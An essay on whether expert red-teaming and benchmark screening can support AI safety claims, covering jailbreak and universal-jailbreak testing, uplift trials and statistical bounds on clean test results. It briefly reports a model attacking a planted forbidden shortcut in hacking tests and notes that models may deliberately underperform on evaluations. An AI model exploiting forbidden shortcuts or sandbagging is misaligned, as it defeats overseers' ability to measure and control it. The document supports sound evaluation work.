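# How Much Expert Red-Teaming Is Enough Before a Model's Safety Claims Can Be Trusted

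## What red-teaming is and what a safety claim says

Red-teaming an artificial intelligence model means deliberately attacking it to learn what harm it can do or help someone do. Developers red-team their models before release, alongside cheaper automated tests, and then tell the public that the model is safe enough to use. With a release date approaching, a developer must decide whether its test scores justify using its limited hours with experts in weapons or hacking. It must later decide whether the hours it used are enough to support its safety claim.

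The term "red-teaming" comes from American war games, where a red team played the enemy. It reached AI through cybersecurity, where its meaning is fairly settled, but in AI its meaning varies. After a December 2024 workshop for testers, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people use the term both for breaking a model's safeguards and for measuring what the model can do. Expert red-teaming covers both, with skilled people searching for harmful abilities in a model or for ways to defeat its safeguards.

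### Benchmarks and experts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model, usually by machine. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes a benchmark from the industry group ML Commons that has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and uses a second AI model to grade the answers. Running an existing benchmark on another model takes little extra work, and the scores are comparable. Expert red-teaming results are not comparable in this way, because testers follow up any hint of weakness they see and so no two exercises use the same prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes how open-ended red-teaming changes the test distribution as new attacks turn up.

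The difference in cost is large, though no company publishes full accounts. Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical first exercise, covering one kind of harm (eating disorder content) in one chatbot, would take 143 person-days, even with a language model helping to multiply the prompts. Running the attacks would take 55 of those days, and planning, analysis and writing up would take the rest. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI brought in 50 outside experts for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour. That comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours and at most about $200,000 in fees, a small sum for a leading AI company. Shortages of qualified people and calendar time limit red-teaming more than money does. One interviewee told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content.

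Coverage is harder to compare. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated attackers now find more weaknesses on the standard benchmarks than human attackers do, faster and for less money. It also notes that teams in a handful of countries wrote those benchmarks, in English, and built in their own assumptions about who the users and attackers are. A model can therefore pass every benchmark and still fail in ways those teams didn't consider. Experts can look for such failures, but only in a few areas. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, explains that in a fixed amount of time a tester can either study a model's help with one type of cyberattack thoroughly and learn nothing about phishing, or sample many types and know none of them well.

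Specialists can also test for knowledge that is too dangerous to publish. A public benchmark on weapons has to leave out the most dangerous questions and answers, but a specialist can use them in private. Developers may not be able to hire that specialist, however. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that much of the expertise on national-security risks sits inside government agencies. Private benchmarks solve part of the problem. Anthropic now tests biological design skills on unpublished sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics, which also keeps the answers out of training data.

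Benchmarks often begin as red-teaming. Anthropic described a loop in which experts first probe a model by hand, then standardise their approach, then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations that become an automated test. This makes expert work repeatable, but the test is built from attacks somebody had already thought of, and it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two older tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, because recent models had saturated them and scores could barely distinguish one model from another.

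### Claims about ability and claims about safeguards

"This model is safe" can mean two things. A *capability claim* is that the model cannot give serious help with a given harm, even without safeguards. A *safeguard claim* is that, although the model has this ability, its safeguards keep misusers from using it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains one of each, about the same underlying model. Mythos 5.1 is the version with looser safeguards, for vetted users; Fable 5.1 is the public version. The capability claim is that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for the rare specialists whose scarcity currently holds back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons, a threshold that the company calls CB-2. The safeguard claim concerns hacking. Anthropic concedes that the model is as strong as any it has released, and reports no evidence of a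 critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.)

Suppose an expert spends a week trying to get weapons advice from the public version of a model and gets none. This is direct evidence for a safeguard claim, because the protections held against one skilled person for one week. But it is almost no evidence for a capability claim, because the expert can't tell whether the model is refusing or doesn't know the answer. To support a capability claim, the expert has to fail with the safeguards off. That is why Anthropic gave its weapons experts mainly a "helpful-only" version, which wasn't trained to refuse. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but the company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

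A successful attack also affects each claim differently. If a tester gets through the safeguards and the model produces confident nonsense, the attack undermines the safeguard claim but not the capability claim.

A claim that a model lacks a capability also needs more than a failed attempt. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out an "inability argument" for such claims. A red team works out how people could cause disaster with an unrestricted model, then designs "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. The model fails these tasks, even after extra training meant to draw out the ability. The argument holds only if that training reliably draws out abilities, the model stays incapable as it learns or changes in use, and the red team is about as good at thinking up harmful plans as the people who will later try. The test result establishes only that the model failed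 the tasks. The condition about the red team's skill seems the hardest to check, since it compares the testers with people they have never met.

Anthropic's CB-2 judgement is supported by specific weaknesses that experts recorded. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, went along with bad framings, and made mistakes that took real expertise to catch. Such errors are better evidence of a model's limits than refusals to answer. But claims about a model's limits are getting harder to make. In June 2026 Anthropic called its judgement on the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As these claims become harder to make, developers have to rely more on claims about safeguards.

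*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, makes the same division in two steps. Tests of dangerous capabilities first show whether a model needs protections, and red-teaming then shows whether those protections are sufficient.

### Universal jailbreaks, uplift and safety cases

Some jailbreaks get a model to give a single rude or mildly improper answer, while others unlock a wide range of dangerous ones. In July 2026, Anthropic observed that the field still had no agreed scale for telling them apart. Developers worry most about the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all of a class of requests it should refuse. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards explains that a trick that works once is of little use to someone trying to build a weapon with a model's guidance,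 because the company expects that person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Testers need a more precise definition than "nearly all". In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against these attacks, red-teamers received eight forbidden questions and had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model with no safeguards. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" could therefore hold even if one strategy drew detailed answers to six of the eight questions, and how reassuring the finding is would depend on which six.

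Which version the experts attacked also matters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced a prototype defence that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, but the announcement cited synthetic evaluations for it, and the thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on the less practical prototype.

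*Uplift* is how much having the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Capability claims are about uplift, which an alarming transcript doesn't measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone asks whether the content lets a user do something they couldn't already do with a library or search engine. The answer varies with the user. CSET points out that a hacker's uplift depends on existing skill, on how the hacker uses the model, and on the network under attack, and that testing the model alone leaves out the network.

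Experts also disagree about how much uplift a model provides. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3, and a third gave it a 0. When ratings vary this much, choosing a different chemist could change the finding.

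A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that a safety case covers a specific use in a specific setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current model using an inability argument, which lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. A safety case for a model that has crossed a red line must rely on the model's safeguards instead. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

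### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One working example would disprove the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but a thousand failed attempts would not prove it, because people can give a model an unlimited variety of inputs and testers can try only a finite number.

The example must be reproducible, because a single flagged output may be a grading error or a fluke. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this precise for claims about whether a model can produce some harmful output at all. A reproduced failure is strong evidence if the test procedure is careful enough to rarely raise false alarms. A clean result is a test in which nobody found a harmful output or a successful attack. When the harm is rare, a clean result barely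 changes the odds that the model can produce it, because the testers would probably have found nothing even if it could.

OpenAI has made the same concession about its own results. It gave GPT-6 Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test used only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. The test examined the model's conduct and was not an expert attack on it, but red-teaming results are limited in the same way.

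Clean results can still be informative. When a harm is common, its absence is surprising, and Kaur shows that a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size can then outweigh a single observed failure. One failure also doesn't refute every safety claim. "Fewer than one in a hundred of these requests gets a harmful answer" can be true despite several failures. "An attacker would need at least a hundred hours" is consistent with any number of break-ins that took longer, but a single ten-hour break-in refutes it. Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, as if it settled such questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats it as an open question under what conditions that rate measures a system's safety at all.

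Red-teaming can only be enough for a stated claim at a stated level of confidence. Fifty expert hours might reasonably support the claim that a curious amateur won't break the safeguards in an afternoon, but they would be very little evidence that the safeguards can withstand a funded group with months to spare. Shah and colleagues would give testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may put in much more effort than testers do. "We found no critical jailbreak" describes the result of a search, not what either kind of attacker could do, and readers can only weigh it if they know how hard the testers looked.

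### When to start and when to stop

A developer still has to decide when a benchmark score warrants expert red-teaming and, if the experts find nothing, when they can stop.

Deciding which models get expert testing and deciding when that testing can stop constrain each other, most obviously through the budget. Call the score that triggers expert testing the screening threshold. A developer with 2,000 expert hours a year can give 500 to each of four models. If it lowers the threshold so that twenty models qualify, each gets 100 hours, and a clean result for any of them supports a weaker claim. If a demanding stopping rule means that every model that crosses the threshold requires 500 hours of testing and a month's delay, the developer has a reason to set the threshold where few models cross it.

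In Kaur's decision rule, the evidence required grows with the harm that releasing a dangerous model would cause and with the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. A high benchmark score raises those odds, so a model far above the threshold needs more expert testing than one that barely crossed it, even if the experts find nothing in either.

Experts don't test models below the threshold, so the safety claims for those models rest entirely on the benchmark. Anthropic says it may leave out its most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible as long as the less laborious tests can identify which models those are.

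## When a benchmark score should trigger expert red-teaming

A developer that reserves its experts for high-scoring models is using the benchmark as a screening test, much as a doctor uses a cheap blood test to decide which patients need a biopsy. Here, a dangerous model is one with the harmful ability the experts would look for. The screen's *sensitivity* is the percentage of dangerous models that score at or above the threshold for expert review. Its *specificity* is the percentage of harmless models that score below the threshold and so take up no expert time. For a given benchmark, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so raising both requires a better benchmark.

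If a harmless model scores above the threshold, experts spend some weeks on a red-teaming campaign that wasn't needed. It is worse for a dangerous model to score below the threshold, because no expert examines it and the developer may release it without the protections it needs. That model could then help someone kill people. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that developers may prefer to send too many models to experts rather than too few.

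### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 20 models, 4 of them dangerous. Its screening step, or gate, has 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and its expert red-teamers catch 90% of the dangerous models they examine. On average, the gate sends the experts 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 4 of the 16 harmless ones, so they run 7.6 campaigns. They catch 3.24 of the 3.6 dangerous models. The other 0.76 dangerous models go undetected, 0.4 because the gate missed them and 0.36 because the experts did.

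If the developer lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 40%, it sends 3.96 dangerous models and 9.6 harmless ones to the experts, or 13.6 in all, and 0.44 dangerous models remain undetected. Nearly all of these are now models that the experts examined and missed, so lowering the threshold further would help detect very few more.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | No gate |
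|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 75% | 99% / 40% | none |
| Models sent to experts | 7.6 | 13.6 | 20 |
| Dangerous models never sent | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Dangerous models the experts miss | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous models undetected | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Lowering the threshold takes about six more campaigns and catches about a third of a dangerous model on average, or one for every 18 extra campaigns. Removing the gate after that takes 6.4 more campaigns and catches only 0.036 of a model, or one for every 179. A developer willing to run up to 50 needless campaigns to avoid releasing one dangerous model should therefore lower the threshold but keep the gate. At Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days for a first exercise, 18 campaigns would take one person about twelve years, which is worth doing if the alternative is helping someone build a biological weapon.

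The table's figures also hold only if campaigns stay equally thorough as their number grows, which isn't possible with a fixed budget of expert hours. A budget of 2,000 hours allows about 263 hours per model at the higher threshold and about 147 at the lower one. If the shorter campaigns catch fewer than 82% of the dangerous models, instead of the assumed 90%, lowering the threshold without adding expert hours leaves more danger undetected.

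The sensitivity figure is also very hard to measure. If experts test only high-scoring models, the developer never learns which low-scoring ones were dangerous. It could send the experts a few low scorers at random, but in the example only about one in 31 of the models below the higher threshold is dangerous, so a handful of campaigns would probably find none. An easier check is to run the benchmark on a *positive control*, a model the developer already knows to be dangerous, and see whether it scores above the threshold. This would expose a gate that fails badly, but telling 90% sensitivity from 99% takes many such models.

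### How companies move from cheap tests to deep ones

The Frontier Model Forum describes three successive assessments, each more expensive than the last. A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with an earlier one, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. The developer can stop there if the new model is weaker than one it already considers safe without safeguards, or if the new model is about as capable as one with adequate safeguards and will get the same safeguards.

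If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer moves to a *bottleneck assessment*. Experts identify the skills or knowledge that would-be attackers usually lack, and the developer uses benchmarks, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials to test whether the model supplies them. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can run a *threat simulation*, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for the attack with and without the model. These simulations are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

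Expert red-teaming usually begins at the bottleneck stage. Whether a developer goes that far depends on how close it thinks the model might be to a dangerous level of ability, and how reliably it thinks benchmark scores translate into what people could do with the model. A modest improvement in scores can pass without deeper testing if the model is far below the dangerous level, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put it near that level. If the model is already close, a small improvement could matter a great deal. Many developers may also decide in advance that a certain size of improvement, or a certain period of time, will trigger a fuller assessment however safe the model looks.

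Expert red-teaming can be warranted even without a high benchmark score. The Forum suggests that a model that gains the ability to process images or other inputs useful in a laboratory may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, because the test may have gone wrong or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

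Before running a benchmark, some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests using computation as a first filter and then comparing the model with a reference model. Computation is easy to measure, but the Forum concedes that more of it doesn't always mean more risk. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences could pose more risk than a much larger chatbot, and the Forum's earlier report makes an exception for such specialised models.

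The companies' published thresholds don't settle when to call in the experts. As the Frontier Model Forum listed them in February 2026, the thresholds for hacking were:

- **Amazon:** the model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation.
- **Anthropic:** the model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks.
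- **Google DeepMind:** the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Microsoft:** the company grades models by level. At the lowest, a model can help gather public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

These descriptions identify the ability that would require stronger safeguards, but they give no benchmark scores. The deeper tests are supposed to detect that ability, so the screening threshold has to be lower, at the point where the developer begins to suspect that the model has it. A developer that waited for proof of "material uplift" before calling in the experts would need the cheaper screening test to provide evidence that the expert tests are meant to provide.

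The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreement on what makes uplift "significant", how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or how test performance translates into risk. Given the same score and similar rules, one company might call in experts while another released the model.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a safety margin for better prompting and tools that appear after release, or to treat their results as valid only for a limited time, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be or how long the results should stay valid. A margin is easiest to apply to a number, so a developer with no numerical screening threshold can't easily show that it left a margin.

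OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the most severe risks the company tracks, including biological and chemical weapons. Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" often enough to keep up with frequent model updates, and conducts expert-led "deep dives". An internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides. According to AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a good reason to set the score that triggers expert red-teaming well below the level that would cause alarm.

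The release of Astra is an example of this process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in the model. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reported that further evaluations had confirmed this ability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

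"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, because it requires the developer to show that the model is safe. But it isn't a benchmark threshold, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would apply it the same way to the next model. The rules may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

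### Whether scores predict real danger

A benchmark score is a useful trigger for expert red-teaming only if high-scoring models tend to be the dangerous ones. The best evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have compared benchmark scores with what people manage to do in a laboratory.

The best models now outscore human experts on some biology benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than they did. Every frontier model the institute tested also beat the experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. METR (2026), a research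 group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Some of this ability carries over to physical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with software, such as writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

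The results are less clear when a beginner has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols or guidance on which materials to use.

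Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference, but with only nine successes, the trial could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

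Other measures in the trial slightly favour the models. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a twofold increase but not a tenfold one, so the trial is better evidence against the larger effect.

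Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the result was only partly explained by beginners lacking hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on assembly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a chance of succeeding, up to 41% of them did.

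Although the models beat experts on benchmarks, they often gave bad advice about choosing the pieces, a task that requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The researchers think new trials could show more uplift, though nobody can know until someone runs one.

The evidence is also mixed on whether using a model more helps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between model use and success in their cell-growing task. Persistence could explain the institute's result, since persistent people may both ask more questions and get more experiments to work.

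Scores are much better at predicting help with work on paper or on a computer. In another UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The review compares these results with the laboratory trial and concludes that benchmark performance doesn't establish that a model can complete an experiment from start to finish.

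If developers in mid-2025 had used "beats the experts" as their threshold for expert red-teaming, their leading models would have met it, though the trial suggests that those models were not yet giving beginners dramatic help. The benchmark therefore looks sensitive but not very specific, and a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. But the trial tested beginners, and the benchmark might give no early warning that a model can help a trained biologist with one difficult step. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the trial's organisers, calls for new study designs to measure how much models help experts.

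According to the essay, evidence of this kind always arrives late because long trials don't fit release schedules, and the main obstacle to running more of them is a shortage of people who can organise them well. The essay recommends a trial every six months to check the benchmarks. The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 had finished in August 2025, and the reanalysis appeared in November 2026, long after companies had replaced the models involved.

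A quick substitute for expert red-teaming can be worse than none. Reflection tested whether beginners could write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with its Beam model than with an existing model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, included no laboratory work, had a significant outlier and didn't reach statistical significance. It still concludes that neither model offers beginners "material bio uplift". The trial can't support that conclusion, because it would probably have had the same result if the models had offered moderate help.

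### Capability scores and resistance to jailbreaks

A model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, is a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards, even though a smarter model might seem better at recognising malicious requests. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' GPQA scores with how well they resisted attacks that people had devised in a public competition. The relationship was very weak, with an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

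The institute thinks a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. Protection can also vary within one model, because companies defend most heavily against biological misuse.

A capability benchmark can therefore help a developer decide whether a model needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards need expert testing. If the developer's safety claim rests on safeguards, experts have to attack them whatever the model scored. A better trigger for this testing is a change in the protections, such as a new filter, a new way of accessing the model, or a new version of the model behind an old filter. An automated set of known attacks might also be a better trigger than a science exam, and the institute's comparison doesn't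 rule that out.

### Saturation and leaked questions

A benchmark stops working as a gate once every new model scores above the threshold, because sensitivity is then 100% and specificity is zero. This happens before the benchmark is saturated in the usual sense, where the best models get nearly everything right, and the models' scores may still be far apart. In the worked example, all 20 models would go to the experts, so the screen would not help the developer decide which ones need red-teaming.

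Thresholds based on human experts have reached this point on several biology tests. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, since a beginner whose work with a model falls well short of expert level probably hasn't overcome the main obstacles. That reasoning still applies to weak models, but it can't rule out risk from frontier models on the institute's troubleshooting questions, where they all beat the experts, or on the three tasks in ABC-Bench.

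Harder tests can again show some of the differences between models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from unpublished laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the evidence that scientists had at a particular moment and must decide what to do next. The researchers then grade its answer against what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Twenty tasks are enough to separate the best agents from the worst, but too few to rank the top two.

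Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the relevant knowledge. A low score on this test may therefore mean only that the agent lacked a hint about where to look, which a user with some training could provide. A developer using such a benchmark as a gate would also have to decide what score is worrying, and could no longer simply choose "better than an expert".

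If a developer raises the threshold on the old benchmark until only a manageable number of models exceed it, it will run fewer red-teaming campaigns, but any dangerous model that scores between the old threshold and the new one will go untested. Unless the developer has evidence that models below the new threshold are harmless, it has chosen that threshold to suit its budget.

A different problem, called contamination, occurs when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them. In most uses of a benchmark, this makes a model look better than it is, but when the benchmark tests for dangerous abilities to decide whether red-teaming is needed, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The usual result is an unnecessary red-teaming campaign.

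The exception is a comparison with an older model. Suppose an approved model scores 70 on a biology benchmark, but 10 of those points come from leaked questions. The developer removes those questions from the training data for a new model, which scores 65. The new model is five points stronger but looks five points weaker, so a developer using a relative capability assessment could clear it without calling in any experts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking training data for test questions and testing both models in the same way. Private question sets, like those of the UK AI Security Institute, also reduce the danger, but they make the results harder for outsiders to check.

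### Whether to skip the gate

If nearly every frontier model passes the gate anyway, a developer could send them all to the experts. The less the developer trusts its benchmark, the stronger the case for doing so. In the worked example, removing the gate after lowering the threshold requires 179 extra campaigns for each extra dangerous model caught, but that figure assumes a sensitivity of 99%, which no developer can verify. If the true sensitivity were 70%, with specificity still at 40%, the gate would leave about 1.5 dangerous models undetected instead of 0.44, and removing it would catch one more dangerous model for every seven extra campaigns.

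Skipping the benchmark gate also saves time when the score is predictable. A company that expects its next flagship model to beat every previous one can book biologists and security specialists months ahead, instead of waiting for a score and then looking for experts in the last weeks before release.

The objection to red-teaming every model is more about experts' time than their fees. Companies now update models often, and OpenAI points out that some improvements don't require a major training run. If every update needed a new campaign, experts would spend much of their time on models that barely differ from ones they had already tested. Splitting 2,000 hours among all 20 models in the example would give each model 100 hours. If campaigns that short caught fewer than 81% of dangerous models, the developer would do better with the original gate and its 263-hour campaigns, provided the gate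 had 90% sensitivity.

This reply is persuasive for minor updates and for models well behind the frontier, where a screen can save most of the work at little risk. It is weak for flagship models because there are few of them, they are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities, and their scores already exceed the thresholds that developers can justify. For these models, the useful decision is how many hours the experts should get. The most expensive studies may need a different arrangement, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift trials periodically on representative models instead of before each release.

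A developer that uses benchmark scores to decide whether minor updates need expert red-teaming should compare each update with the last model experts tested, not the last one it released. Otherwise, ten small improvements could each seem too minor to test but add up to a large change that no expert has examined.

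## What a test that finds nothing proves

Suppose a developer sends 520 harmful requests to a new model and gets no harmful answers. The model might still give a harmful answer to the 521st, but it almost certainly doesn't fail one time in ten, because a model that failed that often would have failed at least once in 520 tries. A clean result therefore sets an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is easy to calculate if the requests are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on the next.

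### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of such requests that draw a harmful answer. The chance of getting through one request without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves standing:

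p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 requests, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. For 2,100 requests, the size of the largest test suite Kaur reviewed, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have never had a disaster with a procedure in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a disaster rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

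Eypasch and colleagues call the bound the "maximum risk", but the true rate can be higher. A model that fails 0.57% of the time will still complete 520 requests without a failure one time in 20. The usual formula for error bars is worse, because with zero failures its margin of error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

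### False certification

A developer can also start from a failure rate it considers unacceptable and ask how often a model with that rate would pass. A clean result for such a model is a *false certification*, and its probability is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable, the common public benchmarks are too small. Kaur calculates that a model with this failure rate would show no failures 59.4% of the time on AdvBench (520 prompts) and 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts). Keeping the chance of falsely certifying such a model below 5% takes 2,995 trials, compared with 299 if the unacceptable rate is 1%. Each tenfold reduction in the unacceptable rate requires about ten times as many trials.

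Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes far more data. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its model fails less than 1% of the time but hardly any evidence that it is safer than its predecessor.

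The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result depends partly on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose that 95 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test with a 5% false certification rate passes 5% of those and all of the acceptable ones. About five dangerous models and five acceptable ones would pass, so a model with a clean result would have a roughly even chance of being dangerous, rather than a 5% chance.

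### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur compares two possibilities. The model is either dangerous, failing at an unacceptable rate, or acceptable, failing at half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance that the dangerous model produces one divided by the chance that the acceptable model does. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

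With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, the dangerous model gets a clean result 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance of danger should lower that only to 44% after a clean result. With an unacceptable rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance of danger falls from 50% to about 7%.

To reach a target ratio τ, the developer needs at least this many trials:

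n = ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)], or about −2 ln τ ÷ p

Kaur's results for four unacceptable failure rates are:

| Claim that a clean result would support | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
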